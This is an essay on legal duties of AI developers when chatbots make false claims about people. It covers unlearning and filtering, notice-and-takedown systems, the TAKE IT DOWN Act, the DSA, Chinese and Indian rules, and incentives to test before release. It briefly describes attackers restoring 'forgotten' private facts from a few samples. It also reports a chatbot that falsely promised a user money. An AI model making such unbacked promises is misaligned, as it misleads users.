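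One approach, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse so that the model becomes worse at predicting the target text. Another, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representations of a topic. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared twelve methods on four models. One test measured whether the methods could remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security while keeping ordinary knowledge of the same fields. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RMU cut accuracy by 48.4 percent on the hazardous questions and by 27.9 percent on the ordinary ones. Three methods changed almost nothing. Four others, including gradient ascent, reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to the level of guessing but badly damaged the model's general abilities.

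An entire field of knowledge is a much larger target than one claim about Marsh. The TOFU benchmark is closer to her case because it tests whether models can forget biographies of invented people. On one version of it, the method introduced in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.970 on a combined measure of forgetting the target and preserving the rest, while seven older methods scored between 0.220 and 0.828. But the models in TOFU learn the biographies in brief extra training, so the biographies are probably easier to remove than a rumor absorbed from many web pages.

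Forgotten material can also return. When Ataee and Triantafillou gave the RMU model a modest amount of further training on the target material, it regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy. Judging by their other figures, that was roughly everything it had lost. The forgetting in *BLADE* also weakened when its developers retrained the model on the forgotten biographies. According to *PrivUn* (2026), an attacker can restore private facts with a few of the original samples, sometimes by including them in a prompt, and common benchmarks don't test for this.

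Outsiders usually can't retrain a model that runs only on its developer's computers, so an accidental return is a more realistic danger there than a deliberate attack. Earlier studies that Ataee and Triantafillou cite recovered forgotten knowledge by training on harmless data, which suggests that a routine update could bring back the accusation against Marsh. The developer would have to ask the model about her again after each update.

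### Retraining

The most thorough measure is to delete the offending documents and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this the gold standard, because documents left out of training cannot have shaped the model's parameters. In 2024, Lee and colleagues wrote that some models took months and cost millions of dollars to train. They considered it "completely unworkable to retrain on each new notice", although a developer could collect complaints and act on them together when it trains its next model.

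Even then, the result is uncertain. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw a recognizable Mickey because its training set included people's own photographs in which the character appeared. A text model can likewise produce a claim about one person by combining what it has learned about others. If it made up the charge against Marsh from general patterns in stories about disgraced doctors, the developer has no single document to delete, and removing every such story would also remove accurate information about real misconduct.

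Training also involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can give very different answers. The accusation might therefore disappear from the next model without any effort by the developer, and a new one about another doctor might appear.

### The answers that get through

Since none of these measures is perfect, a court has to decide how much failure the duty allows. Suppose people ask a chatbot about Marsh 10,000 times a month, and 2 percent of the answers, or 200, repeat the falsehood. After she complains, the developer installs a filter that blocks 95 percent of the false answers, stopping 190 and letting 10 through. The filter also wrongly blocks 1 percent of the other 9,800 answers, or 98. About a third of the answers it blocks are therefore harmless.

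Under a duty of result, the developer must make sure that the falsehood does not appear again, so it breaches the duty ten times a month. Under a duty of reasonable effort, the ten answers are not breaches in themselves, and the court would ask whether the developer could reasonably have done better. Suppose a stricter setting would reduce the false accusations from ten to two but block 392 more harmless answers, for a total of 490. Whether the developer should have used it depends partly on what the blocked answers contain. Losing many answers that give her office address matters less than losing a true report that a hospital had disciplined her.

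The argument for a duty of result is that the developer created the problem. Lee and colleagues write that an unsympathetic court in a copyright case might reason that the company chose to build a model that hopelessly mixes infringing and lawful material, so it can't use the difficulty of separating them as an excuse. Marsh didn't choose how the model was built, and if the clinic receives one of the ten answers the filter missed, it doesn't help her that the filter stopped the other 190.

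But a strict duty would give the developer a reason to block too much. It would be liable for the ten accusations and would owe nothing for the 98 harmless answers. Its safest response would be to put Marsh's name on a blocklist, which would stop all 200 false answers and the other 9,800. Patients who use chatbots to look for a doctor would then hear nothing about her, and she might lose more business that way than from the ten false answers.

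The BGH's autocomplete ruling required only reasonable effort after a complaint. Bogen and colleagues offer as a comparison a 2019 CJEU ruling on search results, which required measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users from reaching delisted links. They recommend that regulators take a similar approach to AI and not seek massive fines from a company that has made reasonable best efforts, even if some outputs still resemble the suppressed material.

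Having a filter should not be enough to show reasonable effort. The developer can test the filter with a few hundred differently worded questions about Marsh and report how many false answers get through. A developer that can't give even a rough estimate has hardly shown that it took care. The developer should also act if Marsh reports one of the ten answers, because that answer shows which wording the filter misses.

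The example also shows a problem with liability based on intent. A developer that measures its filter knows that about ten false answers will get through next month. Read literally, tort law's "substantially certain" test means that the developer intends those answers, however hard it worked to block the other 190. On the same reading, a builder intends the statistically predictable injuries on a large construction project, and courts are generally unwilling to find intent there. Courts would need to distinguish an error rate that the developer is trying to reduce from false answers that it has decided to let the model repeat.

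### Copies that nobody can recall

All of this assumes the developer controls the model. Once it releases an open-weight model, it can correct the next version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. It could ship a filter with the weights, but anyone could remove it. Users can also train the model further, which may undo any unlearning done before release.

Lee and colleagues see two ways courts could respond in copyright cases. A sympathetic court could apply the *Sony* rule and let developers distribute models that have substantial lawful uses. A stricter court could forbid distribution of a model that was trained on unlicensed works and produces infringing outputs, at least after someone has pointed those works out. Open-weight developers would then have to rely mostly on openly licensed or public-domain material. That might reduce infringement, but a model trained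 entirely on lawful text can still produce a false claim that someone committed a crime. For defamation, a duty to recall existing copies would be impossible to meet, and a duty never to release a model that might defame someone would rule out open-weight language models.

A narrower duty is feasible. The developer could test its next release for the claims that people have reported and correct them before publishing the weights. If it still distributes the old version from its own website, it could replace that version too. Neither step helps Marsh when someone keeps using an old copy.

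Websites that store model weights for download are hosts in the ordinary sense. The file has an address, someone uploaded it, and the site can delete it. But deleting a general-purpose model because it sometimes defames Marsh would also remove all its lawful uses. Notice and takedown makes more sense when the file's purpose is to produce unlawful material, as with the add-on models that reliably drew Ultraman. It could also apply to copyrighted text that a model has memorized, if other courts follow the Munich ruling that such a model is itself an unlawful copy.

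Deployers can do much more about a single claim. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can filter its answers or give it a note about Marsh's license. Bogen and colleagues conclude that those who build services on open-weight models have to add such controls themselves. Feng's proposal to send notices to deployers therefore works reasonably well here, provided that Marsh can find them, but if hundreds of companies use the model, she would have to find and notify each one.

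The developer could help by sending corrections to the deployers it knows about, much as software companies send out security fixes. A public list of false accusations would spread them further, so the developer could instead list true statements, such as that Marsh holds a valid license. The list would still not reach someone who runs the model privately on a laptop. If that person publishes the accusation, Marsh's remaining option is to sue them.

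## How notice systems have worked, and how far statutes extend them to AI services

When Marsh complains, someone at the company has to decide whether she is right. Hosts have made such decisions under the DMCA since 1998, and their records give some idea of how often complaints are wrong and how companies handle mistaken complaints.

### Complaints to hosts and search engines

Takedown notices were rare at first. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, cites a 2006 study that found 734 notices to Google in a period beginning in March 2002. Large rights holders then began using software to look for infringement and write notices. Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests, received more than 108 million requests during six months of 2013. According to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, 99.8 percent of them concerned Google's web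 search.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, drew a random sample of requests from this archive, and a team of legal researchers at Berkeley read each one. Nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity. In about 4 percent, the material the sender wanted removed did not match the work it had supposedly copied, which implies about 4.5 million such requests in the full set. Another 15 percent raised doubts about whether the sender had properly identified the work or the copy, and about 7 percent raised a question of fair use.

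The mismatches are the best measure of outright error, because a vague request may still concern a pirated film, and more than two-thirds of the requests pointed to torrent or file-search sites. A critic on a University of Akron blog objects that the sample contained only 1,826 requests, and that data about one search engine can't support reforms of the whole system. The sample size is not a serious problem, because the margin of error on the mismatches is about one percentage point if the sampling was random. The objection about a single search engine is stronger. Google helped pay for the research, although Urban and colleagues state that the company did not direct the work or see the results before publication.

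They separately examined requests about Google's image search, where the senders were mostly individuals and small businesses acting for themselves. Seventy percent of these requests raised serious questions. One person sent 53 percent of all the requests, and all of hers were probably invalid. Of the rest, more than a third were questionable, and nearly one in six raised doubts about whether the complaint concerned copyright at all.

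Neither sample contained any counter-notices, but this is weak evidence that people rarely use them, because the DMCA's counter-notice procedure is meant for hosts, which can notify the account holder, and search engines usually have no account holder to notify. Urban and colleagues' interviews with nearly three dozen companies and notice senders are better evidence. The companies generally called the procedure impractical and said people seldom used it. At most of them, staff still reviewed notices, but the companies that received the most notices had automated much of the work.

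YouTube's own figures show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Its first copyright transparency report, for the first half of 2021, counted about 722 million claims through Content ID, the matching system that Athos refused to use. Uploaders disputed only about 0.5 percent of the claims but won about 60 percent of those disputes. The number of undisputed claims that were also wrong is hard to estimate, since people who dispute a claim probably have better cases than those who don't. YouTube also reported that abusive requests accounted for about 8 percent of the videos named through its web form, which anyone can use. Abuse was much rarer among the rights holders it had approved for its other tools.

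A single false notice can keep people from finding a news article. In spring 2026, the trade publication Press Gazette investigated a company that bought respected news sites and filled them with gambling links. Within days, an anonymous complainant persuaded Google to drop the article from its search results by claiming that it copied an unrelated article in The Verge. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* points out that a ten-second review would have shown that the claim was false. Google restored the article by March 31, but it was missing from search results when interest was probably highest.

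### What carries over to chatbots

Complaints about chatbots will probably look more like the image search requests than the web search requests. Most will come from people writing about themselves, often without a lawyer, through a form open to anyone. A developer can therefore expect many complaints to be wrong and a large share to come from a few people.

The number of complaints is harder to predict. Software can't crawl private conversations the way it crawls the web for copies of a film, but a reputation-management firm could still ask a chatbot thousands of questions for a client and report every unwelcome answer. Each complaint would also take longer to review, because the reviewer would have to check whether a statement is true instead of comparing two articles.

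Companies may face less pressure to remove lawful material over defamation complaints than over copyright complaints. An American copyright owner can claim up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes, without proving any loss, and Urban and colleagues recommend reforming these damages partly because they bias companies toward removal. Defamation law has no equivalent to these damages. Europe's "right to be forgotten" is a closer comparison. Since a 2014 CJEU ruling, people have been able to ask search engines to delist results about them that are inaccurate or out of date, and Google's published figures show that it has refused about half of the pages it has assessed. A company can evidently refuse many complaints from individuals if a wrong refusal usually leads to an order to delist rather than large damages.

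However, mistakes may be harder to discover with chatbots. Anyone who searched for Press Gazette's headline saw a note that Google had removed results, with links to the complaints. When a chatbot stops mentioning something, its users see an ordinary answer and have no reason to suspect anything is missing. A public archive of complaints would solve this but would also repeat the accusations. A developer could instead let outside researchers inspect a sample of its blocks in confidence.

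### The Take It Down Act

Congress nevertheless chose a notice system for intimate images, with fewer safeguards than the DMCA. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes made with AI. That person or a representative sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, gives enough information to find it, states in good faith that it was published without consent, and includes contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

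The Act has no counter-notice procedure and does not require complainants to swear to anything under penalty of perjury. A platform that removes an image in good faith, based on facts that make its unlawfulness apparent, is not liable even if the image turns out to be lawful. Cautious platforms will therefore remove almost anything people report, as the *Zeran* court feared hosts would. Removing too much is easier to defend for intimate images than for news articles, because the harm from intimate images is severe and spreads fast, and the public seldom loses much when a platform removes one by mistake.

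Suppose a former patient uses an image generator to make a fake intimate picture of Marsh. If he posts it on a social network, the Act plainly applies to the network, but it is much less clear whether it applies to the generator. The Act covers services open to the public that either primarily provide "a forum for user-generated content" or "publish, curate, host, or make available" nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of business. A tool that returns a file to one person is hardly a forum, even if the picture could be called user-generated because the patient wrote the prompt. A site that exists to undress people in photographs arguably makes such images available in the regular course of business, but a general-purpose generator that occasionally produces one against its own rules does not.

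The removal duty also applies to images "published on the covered platform". If the generator sends the picture only to the patient, Marsh has no location to report and the company may have nothing to take down. That would change if the service had a public gallery of users' creations. Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained* likewise advises AI companies that coverage depends on what a product lets its users do.

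The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer protection agency, began enforcing these duties on May 19, 2026. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports on the first warnings. In its letter template, dated May 20, the FTC (2026) wrote that it had "reason to believe" each recipient was a covered platform, but that the letter was not a formal determination that the recipient had broken the law. It accused the sites of giving people no way to request the removal of images "appearing on the platform". The FTC evidently thinks the Act can apply to some sites that generate images, but it doesn't explain in the letter whether a site that neither displays nor stores those images would have anything to remove.

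The TAKE IT DOWN Act may cover only part of a company that runs both a social network and an image generator. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, read the law as applying to each service rather than to the company as a whole, but note that the FTC has not made clear how broadly it will interpret "service". The Act might cover a generator that is part of the network, but a separate app probably doesn't fit the forum description.

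Even a covered generator would have no duty under the Act to stop making pictures of Marsh. If the patient runs the same prompt again, he gets a new picture, not an identical copy. In its business guidance, the FTC suggests that platforms use hashes to keep removed images from reappearing, but a hash of the first picture would not normally match the second.

State officials have gone further. According to McCarter & English's *Abusive Images Are Posted on an Online Platform*, 35 state and territorial attorneys general demanded that xAI disable Grok's ability to produce nonconsensual intimate images. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology itself, and xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) is critical of both the technology and xAI but also describes the law as badly drafted. Such a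 ban applies before anyone has found and reported an image, so legislators have to separate unlawful uses of a tool from lawful ones in advance.

Platforms that break the federal Act face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC enforces the removal duty, and the Act does not give victims a right to sue platforms for breaching it. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed people to a complaint site if a platform had not acted within 48 hours.

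### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Take It Down Act can't help Marsh with a false sentence, because it covers only images. The EU's Digital Services Act covers illegal content of every kind. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules by designating it a "very large online search engine", a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI's own figure for ChatGPT is 159 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

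The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but doesn't always do so. Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relays a Politico report that it doesn't cover most conversations. On this view, it would apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but perhaps not when the user discusses whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They argue that even if only search is covered, OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, because the DSA requires it to consider "related systems".

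If the narrow reading is right, Marsh's position depends on whether ChatGPT searched the web before answering, which the clinic may not notice. The new duties would cover an answer written after a search but might not cover one written from training alone, even though the latter gives users no sources to check. Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* quotes an earlier warning from an expert, Barata, that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and that regulators would need to distinguish tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborated answers.

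From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. It must also undergo independent audits, give vetted researchers access to data and publish a record of its advertisements. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports possible fines of up to 6 percent of global revenue. The Commission's announcement lists duties to assess and mitigate risks across the whole service, so the article oversimplifies when it describes removing illegal content as one of the new obligations. The complaint procedure in Article 16 of the DSA applies to hosts, so classifying ChatGPT as a search engine doesn't by itself entitle Marsh to have a particular sentence blocked. The classification does give OpenAI a reason to measure how often ChatGPT defames people, whether or not they complain.

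The Commission's choice of category also matters for the hosting exemption. The DSA defines an online platform as a host that stores information at its users' request and spreads it to the public. Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its output is third-party material and given OpenAI a safe harbor. The label would have implied this, but it would not have guaranteed the safe harbor, because a court could still have found that a made-up accusation came from the model and not from a user.

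The DSA's preamble accepts that a search engine may qualify for one of the law's exemptions, depending on what the service technically does in each case. Despite the search engine label, OpenAI could therefore still claim protection for links or passages that ChatGPT merely passes on. The Munich court refused Google that protection for AI Overviews, even though Google Search had long been a designated search engine.

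### China's Interim Measures

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, directly address generated text. They apply to companies that offer generative services to the public in mainland China, including through an API, but not to companies that develop models without offering them to the public.

Article 9 of the Chinese Measures makes providers of generative services responsible as producers of online information content. Earlier Chinese rules had distinguished the people who produce content from the platforms that carry it. Article 14 nevertheless resembles a rule for hosts. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. Article 15 requires a complaint channel with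 published response times, so providers can discover illegal content through complaints.

A stricter draft from April 2023 gave companies three months to train their models not to repeat content that users had reported or that the companies had found themselves. The final text dropped that deadline, perhaps because nobody could promise to meet it. The draft also required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final text requires effective measures to improve accuracy.

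The Measures therefore combine the two positions that divided the Munich court's reasoning. The provider is responsible for the output as its producer, but some specific duties begin only when it discovers a problem. This combination is coherent as regulation, because an agency can impose a general responsibility and also prescribe what to do in an emergency. The Measures leave open whether a victim can claim damages for harm that occurred before the provider discovered the problem.

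Chinese courts have answered such questions by looking for fault. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court decided a case about a website that used another company's model to generate pictures of Ultraman. The court found that the website's operator had infringed copyright. It then considered whether the operator had taken reasonable care, to decide whether to award damages. The operator had no complaint channel, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. The court awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400.

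The operator had blocked the word "Ultraman" after the lawsuit began, but the name of one Ultraman, Tiga, still produced infringing pictures. The court ordered the operator to filter more thoroughly, so that ordinary prompts would no longer produce them. The court refused to order it to delete Ultraman from the training data, because it had not trained the model. This divides duties sensibly between a deployer and a developer, although the developer was not a party and the court did not decide what the developer's duties were.

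The Hangzhou Internet Court applied a similar approach to false information in a case it publicized in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user incorrect details about a university campus and, when he objected, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the company for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that the promise did not bind the company and that ordinary fault liability applied, not strict product liability. It said that providers have a strict duty to review content that the law prohibits. For ordinary inaccuracies, they need only give clear warnings and use the industry's usual methods of improving reliability, and the company had done both. Marsh's claim would test that distinction, because a false accusation of selling prescriptions is an inaccuracy like the campus details, but it injures someone who never used the chatbot.

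The Measures are a poor model for other countries in one respect, because Article 4 prohibits content that undermines state power or harms the national image, and requires generative services to uphold "core socialist values". A duty to stop, remove, retrain and report works as well against criticism of the government as against libel, so its effect on speech depends on which content the law makes illegal.

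### India's rules on synthetic media

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026 and extended them to some AI generators. The amendments cover audio, images and video that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event, but not text. A platform must remove unlawful material within three hours of a court order or government notice, down from 36. It must remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within two hours of the victim's complaint.

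Services that let people create synthetic media have duties even if no one complains. They must use reasonable technical measures to stop users from making certain unlawful material, such as nonconsensual intimate images and deceptive depictions of real people. They must also label lawful synthetic media and, where technically feasible, embed permanent information about its origin. The former patient's image generator would therefore have to try to block his request, which the American Act does not require.

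An intermediary that breaks the rules can lose its safe harbor under section 79 of India's Information Technology Act. That safe harbor protects companies from liability for other people's information, on condition that they don't select or modify what they transmit. A company whose model composes a picture may not meet that condition. If it doesn't, it has no safe harbor to lose, and the deterrent has to come from whatever other law makes the picture unlawful.

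### Deadlines and corrections

| | Trigger | Deadline | Required action | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | A valid request from the person shown or a representative | 48 hours | Remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| EU duties for ChatGPT | Designation; no complaint needed | From January 2027, with yearly risk assessments | Assess and reduce systemic risks; audits and data access | Up to 6 percent of global revenue |
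| China's Interim Measures | The provider discovers illegal content | "Promptly" | Stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report | Warnings, orders to correct or suspension, plus penalties under other laws |
| India's 2026 amendments | An official order, or a victim's complaint about intimate images; for generators' preventive duties, no complaint | Three hours for orders, two for intimate images | Remove the material; generators must also prevent and label | Loss of safe harbor |

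The American and Indian deadlines assume that the company can find a file and delete it. A developer could add a filter for a false claim in that time, but it could not retrain a model, and China's drafters gave up on setting a deadline for retraining. The short deadlines also leave little time to check whether the complainant is right. This is a bigger problem for a claim like Grybniak's than for an intimate image, which itself shows most of what a reviewer needs to know. With only two hours, a reviewer would probably just block the claim.

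A law on false statements could give the developer a few days to block an accusation provisionally if the complainant supplies evidence. The developer could then have several weeks to check that evidence and decide whether to keep the block.

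## What each rule does to testing before release

Most of those deadlines start when someone reports an unlawful output. The developer could often have found the problem earlier by testing the model before release. Whether a developer pays for testing depends partly on how much releasing an untested model would cost it, and that cost differs greatly under the four rules.

### A test that costs $1 million

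Suppose a developer suspects that its new model may confuse people who share a name, as Microsoft's software did with Jeffery Battle. It puts the probability of this defect, p, at 0.2. If the defect exists, the model will accuse 5,000 people of other people's crimes before anyone complains. They will lose $10,000 each on average, so the harm, H, is $50 million. A test that is certain to reveal the defect costs t = $1 million. A repair costs $4 million, whether the developer makes it before release (f) or after a complaint (f′).

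A developer that tests its model, and repairs it if necessary, spends an average of t + pf, or $1.8 million. This is worthwhile for society because an untested model does $10 million of harm on average. But the developer compares the $1.8 million with what it would itself have to pay if it skipped the test.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without testing | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | p(H + f′) = $10.8 million | Yes |
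| Negligence | p(dH + f′) = $10 million × d + $0.8 million | If d is above 0.1 |
| Knowledge rule | pf′ = $0.8 million | No |
| Immunity unless harm is intended | Nothing | No |

Under negligence, the developer pays for the harm only if a court finds out, with probability d, that it skipped a test a reasonable developer would have run. Testing is the cheaper choice even if d is only slightly above one in ten, so courts can miss most skipped tests. Under immunity, the developer doesn't have to repair the model even after a complaint, at least if intent has the narrow meaning the Supreme Court gave it in *Cox*.

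Under the knowledge rule, the developer tests only if testing costs less than waiting for a complaint:

t + pf < pf′, which is the same as p(f′ − f) > t

The left side of the second inequality is the average saving from repairing early instead of late. H does not appear because the developer never pays for the harm. If the developer tests, the repair prevents the harm, and if it doesn't, the harm happens before it knows of the defect. It would make the same choice if the harm were $50 billion. Because early and late repairs cost the same in this example, the developer would not test even if the test cost one dollar.

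Strict liability looks much better in the table, but the table assumes that every victim sues. If the developer expects to pay only a share s of the harm, it tests when p(sH + f′ − f) > t, which here means s is above 0.1. In the earlier example, only fifty of 1,000 defamed doctors found out what the model told people about them. If 5 percent of victims sue in this case too, the developer expects to pay $1.3 million if it doesn't test, so it skips the test even under strict liability. Private answers therefore weaken every rule that relies on victims to bring claims.

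### Other reasons to test

A late repair may cost more than an early one. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer tests under the knowledge rule if the late repair's cost, f′, is above $9 million. It could easily be that high if the developer has to retrain a model that customers already use, or take it offline for a week. But a late repair could also cost less than an early one. If a $500,000 filter for the reported names satisfies the law, waiting costs the developer only $100,000 on average.

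A developer's legal duties after a complaint affect its incentive to test before release. Waiting for complaints is expensive if the developer must then stop the model from confusing namesakes in general, but cheap if it must only block one reported sentence. For an open-weight model, waiting may cost the developer almost nothing, because a court can't sensibly order it to repair copies it can't reach.

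The developer may also lose business when the defect becomes public. That loss adds to the cost of waiting, and in the example it would have to exceed $5 million to make testing worthwhile. The threat of lost business works best for errors that users notice, such as code that doesn't run, but the clinic that turned Marsh down thinks the chatbot gave it useful information.

Customers can demand tests in their contracts, or insist that the developer pay for any losses. A hospital has good reason to demand tests for errors that would injure its patients or expose it to lawsuits. It has less reason to demand tests that would protect Marsh if the knowledge rule also protects the hospital until she complains. If the law instead treated the chatbot's answers as the hospital's own statements, the hospital would want proof that the developer had tested for false accusations. Liability for deployers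 can therefore lead developers to test, even if nobody can sue the developers directly.

Willful blindness can count as knowledge, but the doctrine rarely applies to a developer that simply skips a test. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court required a belief that the fact is highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer that sees a 20 percent chance of a defect doesn't believe that one is highly probable. The doctrine better fits a company that cancels a test because the early results look bad than one that never planned a test. If courts did treat a skipped test as knowledge with probability w, the knowledge rule would work like negligence, and the developer would test when w is above 0.1, the same threshold as for d.

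The effect of a red-flag rule on testing depends on how much knowledge a court infers from a warning sign. Suppose an employee trying out the model sees it confuse a doctor with a convicted namesake, and the developer puts the chance of a general defect at 90 percent. If a court would treat this as knowledge of the whole defect, releasing the model untested costs $48.6 million on average, while testing and repairing it costs $4.6 million. But under *Viacom*, the employee knows about only one false statement, so the developer can correct that statement and release the model. A broader rule would encourage developers to investigate the warning signs they see, but it would also give them a reason to have fewer employees try the model before release.

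### Companies that choose not to know

Shavell (1992) argued in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* that strict liability leads companies to learn as much about their risks as they should. A company that pays for all the harm it causes gets the full benefit of finding a danger early, so it buys information whenever it is worth the price.

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, objected that Shavell wrongly assumed victims could get their evidence elsewhere. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to show, with scientific research, that the chemical can cause that cancer. The manufacturer is usually best able to do this research. If it does none, government programs and victims are unlikely to do it instead, and without it the lawsuit fails. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". In the example,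 a manufacturer that doesn't test keeps s close to zero, so it may not test even under strict liability.

Wagner also describes a "penalty for knowledge". A manufacturer that does careful research may discover a danger and so give plaintiffs the evidence they need. Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose research was state of the art, but others don't, and plaintiffs can often choose where to sue. A jury may also decide that a good testing program fell slightly short. Wagner separates questions that science can't answer, such as those that would require experiments on people, from those that nobody has paid to answer. She argues that courts make victims bear the consequences of both, although manufacturers could answer many of the second kind.

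Ignorance gives chatbot developers less immunity than it gives chemical makers. Cancer from a chemical often looks like any other cancer, whereas anyone who reads the false sentence about Marsh can check it against her license. Her expert can also question the model without the developer's help, if that version is still available. Her main difficulty is finding out that the model produced the sentence. The penalty for knowledge carries over to chatbots more directly, because a test report that lists false accusations is good evidence against the company that commissioned it.

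Laws that make companies reveal what they know can discourage them from learning it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to find out how harmful their products are. Buyers know the average risk of such products but not the risk of a particular one. If disclosure is voluntary, a company announces a good result and keeps quiet about a bad one. Buyers are suspicious of its silence, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never tested. A company with a bad result therefore sells no less than if it had not tested, while a good result raises its profits.

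If the law makes a company disclose every test result, bad results reduce its sales, so testing is worth less and fewer companies do it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure helps buyers make better decisions but leaves companies knowing less. A negligence rule doesn't change this in their model, because companies take enough care to avoid liability. Under strict liability the disclosure rule makes no difference, because buyers expect full compensation and don't care about the risk.

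The knowledge rule has a similar effect to mandatory disclosure, because a bad test result commits the company to an expense it could otherwise have postponed or avoided. But in Polinsky and Shavell's model, the harm falls on buyers. Marsh bought nothing, and a clinic won't necessarily pay more for a chatbot that is less likely to defame job applicants. A developer therefore gains less from announcing a good result than a company in the model does, and has less reason to test.

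The evidence for these theories is thin. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. Her theory predicts such a gap, but the figure doesn't show how much of it liability law caused, because she also blames markets and regulators. She wrote in 1997 that nobody appeared to have measured how liability rules affect testing for slow-acting harms. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2024) cites academic studies of how companies, especially in biomedicine, have manipulated research on their products' dangers. These studies show that companies respond to the threat of liability, but they can't show what the same companies would have tested under a different rule.

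### Evaluations that developers already publish

AI developers do test their models, and they published results, some of them unfavorable, before any American state required them to. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, notes that several companies reported that year that the risk of enabling biological threats had changed with their newest models. A company that cared only about the savings from early repairs would have had little reason to look for such risks, and a company in Polinsky and Shavell's model would not have disclosed them.

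The simple model leaves out other reasons companies have to test. Many people at these companies want to know what their models can do, and some disasters would hurt the company far more than any lawsuit. A report of a dangerous capability also advertises the model as powerful, whereas a report of a toxic ingredient in a crayon gives no one a reason to buy it.

But these evaluations are weak evidence of how developers would respond to a knowledge rule. A finding that a model could help someone make a pathogen doesn't identify an unlawful output or a victim, so it is general knowledge and creates no duty under a rule like *Viacom*'s. A list of doctors whom the model falsely accuses would create a duty for each doctor named. OpenAI's GPT-4 report omits defamation. That could be because companies test less where the results could be used against them, but it could also be because OpenAI thought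 other dangers mattered more.

### Laws that require testing

A legislature can avoid the problem by requiring the test. In the example, the developer then spends the $1 million under every rule, and the rules differ only in what happens when it finds the defect. Under immunity, it can release the model unchanged. Under the knowledge rule, it repairs the model for $4 million rather than risk paying for $50 million of harm that it knew was coming. A testing requirement therefore makes up for the knowledge rule's main weakness.

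This works only if the test gives the developer the kind of knowledge that liability requires. For the two rules to work together, a legislature would have to provide that knowing about a defect is enough, even if the developer can't identify the people it will harm.

A testing requirement would also have to specify a good test. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but need not test with a heavier one or check how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test fire resistance for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is poisonous. A company that fears what it might find has a strong incentive to run only the required test. Regulators also know less than developers about where a new model is likely to fail.

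*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art. The Act leaves the details to standards. Developers must also try to make the models misbehave, and document the results, in order to identify and mitigate systemic risks. *Recital 114*, in the Act's preamble, calls for these evaluations particularly before a model first goes on the market, and allows internal or independent testers. Because the law requires mitigation as well as testing, a developer that finds a serious danger can't comply just by documenting it.

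The Act defines systemic risks as large-scale ones, including foreseeable harm to fundamental rights. A model that defamed thousands of people might qualify, but a false sentence about Marsh would not. The developer also wouldn't have to look for every error that could harm someone.

California and New York rely more on public disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish reports summarizing their risk assessments and any third-party evaluations, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes.

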